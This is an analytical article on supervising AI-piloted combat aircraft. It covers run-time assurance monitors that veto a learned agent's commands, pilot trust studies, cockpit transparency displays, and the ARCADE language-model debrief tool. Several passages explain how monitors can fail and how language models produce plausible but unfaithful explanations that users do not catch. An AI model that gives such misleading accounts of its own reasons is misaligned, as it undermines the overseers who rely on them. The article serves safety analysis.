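DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's description of those limits, which divides them into safety and "ethical" requirements. The safety requirements covered the flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an aircraft can safely fly) and collisions with the ground and other aircraft. The "ethical" requirements covered combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The team trained and tested its agents to comply with both sets.

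A penalty during training makes a violation less likely, but it can't rule one out. Run-time assurance can provide a firmer guarantee, by checking each command before the aircraft obeys it. The official announcements don't describe how the X-62A's own protections worked. Hobbs and colleagues set out the usual design, which has four components:

- a primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, which proposes commands;
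- a backup controller, which can fly a simple recovery;
- a monitor, which predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a limit;
- a switch, which chooses between the two controllers.

Auto GCAS has this design, with the pilot as the primary controller. For a learned agent, one cycle could go like this:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
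3. Starting from that point, the monitor simulates the backup recovery.
4. If the simulated recovery stays within every limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safely, such as a holding circle, the switch passes the agent's command to the controls.
5. If not, the backup controller takes over. It may hand control back as soon as the danger has passed, or keep it until a person resets the system.

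The third step is necessary because an aircraft can be within its limits and already doomed. Suppose a jet is descending at speed $v$ and can accelerate upwards at a rate of $a$. Ignoring any delay, it needs a height above the limit of at least

$$h=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to level off in time. At 200 metres per second, with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, this is 500 metres. A jet 400 metres above the limit hasn't broken it yet, but nothing can now stop it from doing so.

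The check works because each accepted command leaves the aircraft in a position from which the backup can still recover if the monitor rejects the next one. An aircraft that starts safe therefore stays safe whatever the agent proposes, as long as the monitor's predictions are accurate.

None of this depends on how the agent works, so engineers can retrain the agent without verifying the monitor again. That is a great advantage in a programme that rewrites its software between flights. If they also rewrite the monitor, however, they have to verify it again, and the announcements don't distinguish changes to the agents from changes to the safety software.

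Run-time assurance also produces a limited kind of explanation. A log of the proposed command, the flown command and the limit that caused the change would give a faithful account of every override, but it would not show why the agent proposed flying toward the ground. Some designs choose the safe command closest to the agent's instead of switching abruptly, and an operator might not notice those overrides without such a log.

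Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that uses separate monitors and deals with the most critical danger first. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, it avoids the ground, even if that means crossing the boundary. This is clearly the right order, but someone has to decide every such order in advance.

### Measuring trust in the cockpit

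DARPA wanted to know whether pilots would let an AI agent dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Asking pilots afterwards has drawbacks, so researchers at the University of Iowa fitted L-29 jet trainers with sensors that record pilots' physical responses.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, by Highland, Schnell and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine pilots each flew nine scenarios, doing a mission-management task while an autonomous agent fought an opponent. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked over to check on it, and how hard they were working. They compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings of trust.

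The measures are promising because cockpit systems could calculate them during a fight, but they are ambiguous. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may trust it, or may be too busy to look. Highland and colleagues leave for future work whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about right, which is the most important question for safety. SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the trust research, also described comparing trust with the agent's actual abilities as the next step, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

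In a later study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots balance monitoring the autonomy against their other tasks. With the system, pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. The manoeuvres were real, but the agents only appeared to be in control. Greater trust is beneficial only if the agent is trustworthy, so the improvement in performance is the more useful result.

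DARPA held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned flights in the X-62A later that year to calibrate pilots' trust. It is unclear whether those flights took place. The published evidence on trust in dogfighting agents is therefore much more limited than the evidence on Auto GCAS, which came from hundreds of pilots over three years.

### Later flights, and a Gripen at longer range

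Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on May 2, 2024, and the combat demonstrations continued that year. Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) reported a separate field test in which a person in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which worked together against two mock enemies. This test was closer to the wingman's job than a duel is, because a person chose the targets and the agents chose how to attack them.

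*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A had not yet dealt with: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. Two other programmes, AIR and VENOM, are supposed to address some of these gaps. AIR studies teams of agents with incomplete information. VENOM converts operational F-16s into testbeds and aims to feed agents data from the jets' own sensors.

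A Swedish project has already extended AI-flown air combat beyond visual range. On May 28 and June 3, 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea, with a safety pilot who could take back control at any time. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself and used data from the Gripen's own sensors. The project took less than six months from conception to flight.

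Saab (2025), which makes the Gripen, counts three flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two used a simulator and only the third pitted Centaur against a crewed Gripen D. Both accounts may be correct if the real jet fought simulated opponents at first. Either way, this is very little flying. The companies' announcements give no win rate, and Helsing's claim of "human-level capabilities" remains a sales claim because no one has published a comparison.

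Centaur flew the aircraft and cued the pilot when to fire. This keeps a person in charge of the weapon, but it makes the missing explanation more important. In a close dogfight, the pilot can often see the target. Beyond visual range, the pilot has only the sensor picture and can't tell from the cue whether the agent has misread it. If the pilot can't check the reason for the cue in time, the only options are to obey it or ignore it.

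### Would the same substitutes work for an armed wingman?

In these cases, a narrow function, enforced limits, repeated exposure, and a person who could take over served in place of explanations. An uncrewed wingman that chooses its own tactics and carries weapons would make each of these harder to maintain.

Auto GCAS was easy to judge because its function is narrow. It acts only when an alert pilot would already have acted, and nobody disputes that an aircraft should avoid crashing into the ground. Tactics have no agreed right answer, so if the wingman turns away from its target, the turn might be a mistake or a good move that the pilot hasn't thought of. Designers can still separate out narrow functions, such as collision avoidance or returning to base after losing contact, and give each a rule that pilots can learn. But the choice of tactics remains broad however many of these functions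 they separate out.

Enforced limits carry over best, at least for quantities the aircraft can measure. A monitor can keep a wingman above a minimum height or inside an authorised area, whatever commands its policy outputs. It can also block a shot unless the pilot has approved the target. But if the monitor relies on the same faulty track as the policy, it will not catch the resulting mistake, as with the swapped radar labels.

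Combat also makes it hard to find a safe backup manoeuvre. Pulling up avoids the ground, and in peacetime an aircraft can wait safely in a holding circle, but no manoeuvre is safe indefinitely within range of an enemy missile. Run-time assurance therefore can't offer its usual guarantee. Withholding fire is a simpler backup that the aircraft can apply at once. It prevents an unlawful shot but may leave the crewed fighter undefended. Run-time assurance can therefore enforce a commander's restrictions on firing more convincingly than it can protect the wingman.

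Repeated exposure helped F-16 pilots because Auto GCAS behaved consistently and terrain doesn't adapt to it. A squadron could fly with its autonomous wingmen for months and learn how they behave, but an exercise can't fully reproduce an enemy trying to exploit that behavior. Even if fifty sorties with the same software were uneventful, a serious fault could still occur in about one sortie in 17.

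Experience can also mislead people about which aircraft to trust. In a study of fighter pilots working with several drones, Lyons and his colleagues found a "pull-down" effect, in which unreliable drones reduce trust in reliable ones. PsyPost reports that giving the drones different names and stated abilities made no significant difference. Pilots are wrong to trust the reliable drones less if the drones work differently. But if two wingmen run the same policy, a mistake by one is good evidence about the other, and pilots would be right to lose some trust in both.

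Human takeover is the safeguard that transfers least well to an autonomous wingman. The X-62A's safety pilot sat in the aircraft, felt its movements and could fly it by hand. A pilot supervising a wingman is in another aircraft, with a fight to manage and a data link that the enemy may jam. That pilot would probably take over by sending an order such as "hold fire" or "return" rather than by flying the wingman directly. Such an order can prevent a shot, but a missile may be impossible to recall after launch.

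The pilot also has to know when to intervene. In the X-62A tests, the safety pilot's job was to watch the agent, and he could see a dangerous approach to another aircraft. But a wingman that turns away from its target may be following a sound tactic, and ordering it back could send it into a missile. To decide whether to override it, the pilot needs at least a short reason for the turn.

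## Supervising Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight

A short explanation can help a pilot decide whether to override an autonomous wingman, but reading it takes time, and a pilot with several wingmen may receive several explanations at once. Researchers have studied this trade-off in simulators for more than a decade. Pilots in fighter squadrons will soon face it through the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme.

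### The programme in December 2026

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for two uncrewed jets, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, whose prototypes are called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The contracts cover at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance procurement.

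The first aircraft should enter service around the end of the decade. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032, and Aviation Week puts the eventual total at 1,000. If the fleet grew from about 150 aircraft to 500 in roughly two years, many pilots would start working with autonomous wingmen within a short period, with few experienced colleagues to ask for advice.

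In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot became the first fighter pilot to direct a CCA in flight. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, and the drone's own software carried them out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). On October 26, Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The aircraft also practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

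The YFQ-44A fired missiles at digital targets over the Mojave Desert in July, and the YFQ-42A did the same in November. In early December, two of each left Nevada for Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the exercise their largest evaluation to date.

Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing CCAs for service, expects such exercises to build "intangibles like trust in the CCA" (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). He is probably right, since F-16 pilots also came to trust their collision avoidance system partly through exposure to it. But the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it will release only limited details of Emerald Flag, so outsiders may hear that pilots trusted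 the aircraft without learning how often that trust was justified.

### Software bought apart from the aircraft

The Air Force buys the mission autonomy, the software that decides tactics and tasks, separately from the aircraft. Six companies are in a contract pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have production options, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Defence Industry Europe reports that these three are competing through two six-month phases before the Air Force chooses a primary provider. SOFX expects the choice in summer 2027.

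A common government architecture lets different companies' software run on the same aircraft. All three companies flew their software on the prototypes early in 2026, and the tests included passing control from one software pilot to another mid-flight, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026).

This arrangement keeps suppliers competing and lets the Air Force update tactics without redesigning a jet. However, what pilots learned about a wingman in training can go out of date. A pilot might spend a year learning when a Fury tends to break off an attack, then fly beside an identical-looking Fury whose new software makes it break off earlier. The pilot would need to know which software version the aircraft was running and how its behaviour differed from the last version.

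Little is public about how the software makes decisions. Shield AI (2026) says that its program, Hivemind, can go around or engage moving obstacles, carry out tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions, but doesn't say whether these abilities come from neural networks, hand-written rules or a mixture. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, whose learned agent won the AlphaDogfight Trials, so it has the expertise to train such agents, but the Air Force's wingmen may not use one. A press release about an earlier drone test, quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, refers to "skills based unmanned autonomy", which suggests a library of separate behaviours, any of which could be scripted or learned. A display could accurately show the rule behind a scripted turn, but its explanation of a learned turn might be wrong.

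Accounts of the cockpit equipment mostly describe the orders that pilots send. In February 2026, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, through manoeuvres, waypoint changes, patrols and engagements with airborne threats, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI's MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*. A Lockheed Martin executive called such interfaces "simple and intuitive" in Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. It is unclear how much, if anything, the tablet shows about a drone's reasons for its actions.

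### The cost of reading an explanation

On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned at a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the aircraft and their sensors are connected. Cropsey said that mental load was already overwhelming operators in general. For CCAs, he wanted decisions in combat to be largely intuitive, and he compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use.

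Trevithick notes that the Air Force hasn't made clear how many CCAs one person will manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter. The first pilots to control CCAs from the air will fly the single-seat F-22, so nobody else will be aboard to watch the drones.

A rough calculation shows how quickly explanations could use up a pilot's attention. If $n$ wingmen each send $r$ messages a minute and each message takes $t$ seconds to read, the share of the pilot's time spent reading is

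$$\frac{n\,r\,t}{60}$$

Suppose each wingman sends two messages a minute. A bare status report takes two seconds to read, and a report with a reason takes five. These figures are invented but not excessive.

| Wingmen | Status only | Status and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 53% | 133% |

With eight wingmen, the pilot couldn't read all the reasons even if reading were the only task. The averages also understate the difficulty, because messages will tend to arrive together. One enemy missile launch might make every wingman manoeuvre just when the pilot most needs to look outside.

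Wingmen could take up less of the pilot's time by giving reasons only for surprising actions. If one message in ten needed a reason, the reasons from eight wingmen would take up about 13% of the pilot's time. However, developers would have to program the wingman to recognise what would surprise a pilot, and the software will classify some faults as normal behaviour. For example, a wingman that has swapped the labels of two radar tracks could attack the wrong jet without giving a reason, because its software would classify the attack as normal.

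The comparison with a phone has a similar weakness. People can ignore how a phone works because it mostly does what they tell it to. A wingman chooses some of its own actions, so a display that hides the reasons for them is simple only until the wingman does something the pilot doesn't understand.

### Three levels of transparency

The best-known framework for deciding what to display comes from Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who published it in 2014. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model builds on the work of Mica Endsley, who divided a person's awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A transparency display supports each of these with information about the agent:

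| Level | What the display shows | The wingman that turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing: its goal, status and plan | "Turning south, leaving target" |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Missile warning, own sensor" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "Back on target in 20 s, 70% likely" |

A display could sensibly skip the middle level, even though the numbering makes each level look like an improvement on the one below. A pilot who sees that the wingman is leaving and will probably return in 20 seconds may already know enough not to intervene.

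The levels also differ in difficulty. The aircraft's navigation and task software already has the information needed to report the current action. The reason is the hardest level if the policy is learned, because an explanation may not faithfully reflect how the policy chose the action. For the projection, engineers could run a copy of the policy forward in a fast simulation and display the outcome. This would not require knowing the policy's reasons, but the simulation would have to make assumptions about the enemy's next actions, which may be wrong.

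### What happened when operators saw more

The most relevant early experiment is by Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016). Thirty participants each directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant used three versions of the display. One showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also added its projections and uncertainty. Participants completed eight missions with each version, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight.

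A participant who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to reject the bad recommendations without rejecting good ones. Researchers call this calibrated trust, which means relying on a system to the extent that it is reliable in the situation at hand. As the display showed more, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time.

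The lack of a slowdown was surprising because earlier research, notably by Tove Helldin in Sweden, had found that more transparent systems improved performance and the calibration of trust but slowed responses and increased workload. A sample of 30 is too small to rule out a modest delay. One second would hardly matter when choosing a plan to guard a base, but it could matter a great deal when a missile is approaching.

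Mercado and colleagues designed the agent's mistakes to come from information it had not taken into account, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence. The participants had that information, so they could notice what was missing when the display showed the agent's reasoning. The same could happen in a cockpit if, for example, the wingman plans a route through airspace that the pilot has just heard is dangerous. Displaying the reasoning would not help if the pilot and the wingman were both relying on the same false radar track, because the reasoning would look sound to the pilot.

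More information can also make people less careful. Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of vehicles through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes, some of them bad. Explaining the agent's reasoning made participants less likely to accept suggestions complacently, without adding to their workload. A third version of the display also showed how old the agent's information was, which participants found ambiguous, and complacency rose again. For a wingman, "track 8 seconds old" might have the same effect unless the pilot knows at what age a track becomes unreliable. The display could instead mark the track as too old to shoot on.

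### When explanations make people too trusting

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations reduce it, in tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the people and AI together more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did.

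This seems to conflict with Mercado's result. The most likely explanation is that Mercado's participants had facts the agent lacked and could check its reasons against them, while Bansal's participants had only the same text as the AI. Pilots will encounter both situations. Reasons are most useful when the pilot can compare them with something independent, such as orders, another sensor or the view from the cockpit.

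Over-reliance is easy to miss in an overall score. Suppose a wingman's requests to break off an attack are justified 95% of the time. With a plain display, pilots approve 90% of the justified requests and half of the unjustified ones. A new display with persuasive reasons raises these figures to 99% and 90%. The share of correct decisions changes as follows:

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.50=88\%\quad\rightarrow\quad0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.10\approx95\%$$

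The new display looks much better, even though pilots using it catch one unjustified request in ten instead of one in two. With an agent as unreliable as Mercado's, which was right in five missions out of eight, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score from 75% to about 66%, and an experimenter would have seen the harm at once. Tests of a mature wingman should therefore report separately how often pilots reject its mistakes, and experimenters will have to introduce mistakes deliberately to get enough of them.

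People are also bad at watching for rare failures, so results from error-prone agents are a poor guide to how well people will supervise reliable ones. Mercado's participants could expect several mistakes in a single block of missions, which gave them reason to stay alert. A pilot whose autonomous wingman has behaved well on fifty sorties will probably watch it less closely on the fifty-first, no matter how good the display is.

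### Novices and experts

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja et al., 2021) examines how explanations affect people who work alongside an agent rather than approve its plans. Participants built a house in the video game Minecraft with a software teammate. Some received no explanations, some saw messages about what the teammate was doing, and some saw a decision tree showing how it chose its actions. A first experiment found that explanations could improve people's awareness of what the teammate was doing and would do next.

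The second experiment measured team performance. Novices benefited from the extra awareness but were prone to overload. Experts performed worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that, for experts, paying attention to the explanations hurt performance more than the information helped.

The first CCA pilots will be experts at flying an F-22 but novices at supervising autonomous wingmen. The experiment didn't include this combination, since its experts were good at the task itself, so its results don't establish that fighter pilots should have as few explanations as possible. Pilots may need reasons during their first months with a wingman, find the same reasons a nuisance a year later, and need them again after a major software update.

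A decision tree also takes much longer to read than a line of text, so the experiment is stronger evidence for keeping trees out of the cockpit than for removing short reasons.

### Reading about a teammate or flying with it

Explanations take up less attention in flight if people receive them beforehand. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of introducing people to an agent before a mission. A model card is a short document that describes what a machine-learning model is for, how it performs and where it fails.

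The 60 participants were from a university, aged 18 to 39, and all had played video games. Each flew one aircraft in a two-dimensional reconnaissance game while an agent flew another. The team had to identify targets and could earn extra points by identifying the weapons of hostile targets. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range and risking damage. The agent's aircraft was tougher than the participant's, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work.

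The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One read a six-page model card about the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another flew a practice round with the agent. The control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
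| Model card | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

Neither kind of preparation significantly improved scores, but both changed how people played. The prepared groups sent the agent after weapons more often than the control group, especially in the first two rounds. The control group began to discover the same tactic later. Learning it sooner is a small advantage in a game, but a pilot who needs two real missions to find out what a wingman is good at may not survive them.

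The model card also made people cautious. Many of its readers left all the dangerous work to the agent. This strategy typically earned about 1,300 points, with 600 for finding every target and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To earn a further bonus for finishing early, the human had to identify some of the weapons as well. The best players earned both bonuses, but many who tried lost more points through damage than they gained. If the points reflected what a commander wanted, the model card's readers would have been dependable but seldom excellent, which might suit an air force well.

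People who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it set its own priorities. Some in the other groups avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during a scored round. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining a document with structured training and time to experiment freely, but they did not test the combination.

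The study's quiz asked participants what the agent would do in three situations. The control group averaged 1.5 correct answers, which is what guessing would produce if every question offered two answers, as the published example does. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The agent favours a quarter of the map only if it contains at least seven more unknown targets than the next-densest quarter. When one question asked what the agent would do with a difference of six, only 45% of the model card's readers answered correctly.

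In interviews, 23 participants said it was useful to know how the agent made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found its formulas too complex to use while playing. The participants who knew most about AI tended to do slightly worse on the quiz after preparation than those who knew less, perhaps because they expected the agent to work like other systems they had seen.

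Seven participants kept sending the agent detailed waypoints and neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed and took heavy damage, and some failed a round. Other participants never gave the agent a command. How much control participants exercised made no significant difference to the score. Cropsey's warning is about data sent to the pilot, but constantly sending detailed waypoints would overload a pilot too, and a display full of detail about each wingman might encourage it.

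The agent in this study followed rules that its designers had written, so they could describe it accurately in six pages. A model card for a learned policy would have to rely more on tests. It could report that the wingman broke off 4% of simulated attacks, mostly after losing its radar track, but the developers might not know whether losing the track was the cause.

### Before take-off or in the cockpit?

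These experiments were very different from flying a fighter. Mercado's participants chose plans at a desk, Paleja's built houses, and the model-card study involved no physical danger. Fighter pilots are selected and trained over years to divide their attention, so they may cope better with a busy display than students do. But they will also be flying a jet under high acceleration and under attack. The finding least likely to hold in a cockpit is that transparency added no workload.

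Helldin and her colleagues tested fighter pilots with a program that classified targets, and Smith and Schnell ran flight tests with pilots in real aircraft. Neither studied a pilot fighting alongside several armed wingmen controlled by machine-learned software. Experiments with students are better for identifying kinds of mistakes, such as complacency and micromanagement, than for predicting how often pilots will make them. Developers could use the results to decide what to test in realistic simulators, then run those tests with the squadrons that will receive the aircraft.

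The explanations in these studies were also mostly correct accounts of simple agents. The experiments therefore show how people respond to accurate explanations, but provide little evidence about plausible ones that misrepresent why a neural network made its decision. Researchers could study this by giving pilots a mixture of faithful and unfaithful explanations and testing whether they can tell which are which, though they probably can't in a fast fight.

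Even so, the evidence is good enough for a provisional division between what pilots should learn before take-off and what they should be told in flight. Before take-off, they should read general information about the wingman: what it does well and badly, when it usually breaks off, its known faults, and what changed in the latest software. They should then practise with the same software in a simulator, including sorties on which the wingman makes mistakes, because practice without mistakes would mainly teach them to trust it.

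The cockpit display should show what the wingman is doing and what it plans to do next, so the pilot can decide whether to intervene. It should also show a reason for the wingman's behavior if that reason could change the pilot's decision and the pilot has some way to check it. For example, "Missile warning, data link only" is worth showing because the pilot may know that the enemy is jamming the link. A list of the inputs that most influenced the network can wait until after landing because it doesn't meet these conditions.

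If most people who have just read a six-page document can't say what an agent will do with a difference of six targets, pilots are unlikely to remember a threshold such as their wingman abandoning an attack after four seconds without a radar track. Training can teach them that the limit exists, but the display would have to count down the seconds.

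## Questioning the aircraft after the mission: the ARCADE tool

Explanations that take too long to read in the cockpit can wait until the aircraft have landed. Fighter pilots already spend hours debriefing after a mission, reconstructing the flight and working out what went wrong. The Air Force wants to debrief its autonomous wingmen too, and one of its units is testing ARCADE, a program that answers pilots' questions about what a wingman did.

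### The empty chair in the debrief

In the Mitchell Institute podcast episode *CCA and Pilots*, former F-15 pilot Ray O'Mara describes how pilots usually review a mission. They establish what happened and compare it with the plan. Where the two differ, they ask whether the pilot had a good reason to depart from the plan, and then look for the cause.

Mike Benitez, a former Air Force weapons officer who now works for Shield AI, sorts the causes of mistakes into perception, decision and action. A pilot who fails to dodge a missile may have missed the warning, noticed it but chosen the wrong manoeuvre, or chosen the right manoeuvre but flown it badly. The pilot would need different practice to correct each of these mistakes.

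The cause may also come well before the visible mistake. In Benitez's example, a pilot dies or runs out of missiles because of something that happened five and a half minutes earlier. Finding such a cause takes skill and time. O'Mara recalls days of more than 12 hours after a fight with four aircraft on each side, and says the most important lessons came when everyone was tired. Benitez found that better recordings made debriefs more efficient. Four F-15Es can produce 32 screens of video between them, and instructors knew which screen to check.

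Pilots also question each other. At Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs. In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Jensen describes looking a wingman in the eye and repeatedly asking "why" until the error in perception, decision or execution emerges.

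An uncrewed wingman has no pilot to question after a mission. At early demonstrations, software engineers searched through code and results for answers, but Jensen's unit soon decided that this would not work in a pilots' debrief. Benitez expected that, as a stopgap, a support representative would look up the data and answer questions on the aircraft's behalf. Jensen wanted to ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what the aircraft did and why.

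### What ARCADE does

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, is developing ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine) with Jensen's unit. ARCADE takes in pre-mission information and flight data, analyses them, and lets pilots ask about the mission. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, wants pilots to be able to query the data as if the autonomous agent were in the room.

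The laboratory delivered a prototype for testing in early July, almost certainly in 2026. Its announcement omits the year, but Jensen said in February 2026 that work with the laboratory had begun, and ARCADE was still not among the recent items on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news page on June 10 of that year.

Groll acknowledges that pilots could find the same information by studying the raw data, but ARCADE is meant to save time in a debrief where they may ask dozens of questions. This makes sense for questions such as "When did you detect the second aircraft?", because the answer is a time in a file. "Why did you turn?" is harder to answer, since the file may not contain a reason.

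The laboratory has not disclosed which flight data ARCADE receives. In February, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the CCA programme, told the panel that his team was still learning what commands and logic it could extract from the mission autonomy for a debrief. Helfrich considers the debriefing capability part of the weapon system. This is encouraging because recording a program's internal state is much easier if developers plan for it from the start.

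Andrew Heier, who leads the ARCADE work, says that hallucination and bias affect the program as they do public language models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Even a low rate would matter in a long debrief. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that 40 answers were all right would be

$$0.95^{40}\approx 13\%$$

On average, two of the 40 would be wrong, and the pilots wouldn't know which.

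Heier adds that commercial language models don't use words the way Air Force pilots do. For example, pilots call "blind" when they can't see a friendly aircraft and "no joy" when they can't see the enemy. A model that confused the two could misidentify a mistake and still sound fluent. The laboratory says "novel AI advances" and feedback from the unit addressed these problems, but its announcement doesn't describe the methods or give an error rate.

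### From Minecraft to Nellis

ARCADE builds on an algorithm from SMMAAL (Shared Mental Model Alignment via After-Action expLanations), a research project the laboratory funded itself. Hosea Siu led the project with Rohan Paleja, whose earlier Minecraft experiment found that explanations during a task could slow experts down. The idea for SMMAAL came after the researchers learned from a unit that flies MQ-9 Reaper drones how much pilots rely on debriefs to improve their teamwork.

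Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) describe a version for Minecraft in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*. A person and a software agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards the person can replay synchronised videos from both points of view, with the agent's decisions marked on the timeline, and type questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

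With every question, the tool sends GPT-4 two text files and the time at which the person has paused the replay, but not the videos. One file is a timeline of events, such as changes in the agent's position, inventory or action. The other, written beforehand, describes the mission and the agents and can include how each agent makes decisions.

In the paper's example, the agent keeps chopping wood although the person already has enough for the whole house. The person asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in. The tree has five phases and moves from one to the next as the house reaches certain levels of completion. The agent's log includes the phase, the active branch and the selected decision, so GPT-4 can look up the answer. If GPT-4 copies the entry correctly, the explanation is faithful, because the tree controlled the agent.

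A learned policy has no such entry to look up, and a written description of it, such as a model card, would rest largely on tests. If the description stated that the wingman breaks off to evade missiles, a language model could reasonably cite a missile whenever one was in the air, even if the policy had broken off for another reason.

Gu and colleagues did not test the tool on people. They propose an experiment in which participants build three houses and, after each one, either use the tool or don't. The researchers would add random faults to the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether participants could identify them. This would also be a good test for ARCADE, because the types of fault match the categories that pilots use and the experimenters would know the right answers.

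MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *RAAINS26 Agenda* (2026) lists a March 2026 talk by two of the paper's authors, Isabelle Hurley and Melanie Platt, about a "debrief engine" for AI teammates. It is unclear whether the laboratory has since run the experiment. The research behind the tool that pilots are testing at Nellis includes no published evidence that it helps people understand an agent.

### Clear answers that may be wrong

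Unlike a fixed report, a dialogue lets a pilot follow up on whatever seems odd. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) suggests that dialogue may also be a more natural form of explanation. But the language model answering the questions did not fly the aircraft. When it answers "I turned to avoid the missile", it is producing a post-hoc explanation, and the first person makes a guess sound like a first-hand account.

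Studies of robots show that a language model's explanations can be clear but wrong. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Miguel González-Santamarta and others gave a language model a robot's logs and had significant trouble getting accurate explanations. In 2024, David Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues added a search step that finds relevant log entries and passes them to the model. People found the explanations clear and understandable, but the explanations were not consistently accurate.

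*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model even less to work from, generating explanations only from an agent's observed states and actions, whatever kind of policy produced them. It aims for "plausible" explanations with few hallucinations, and reports that people found them as helpful as a human expert's. The method is useful for summarising behaviour, but these results aren't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because two policies can behave identically in every observed situation for different reasons.

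Pilots may not notice the errors either. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) reports a user study of this kind of explanation in which participants showed no significant preference for explanations without hallucinations over those with them, even though they could see what the agent did next and so had some way to check. The laboratory should therefore not judge ARCADE by whether pilots like its answers.

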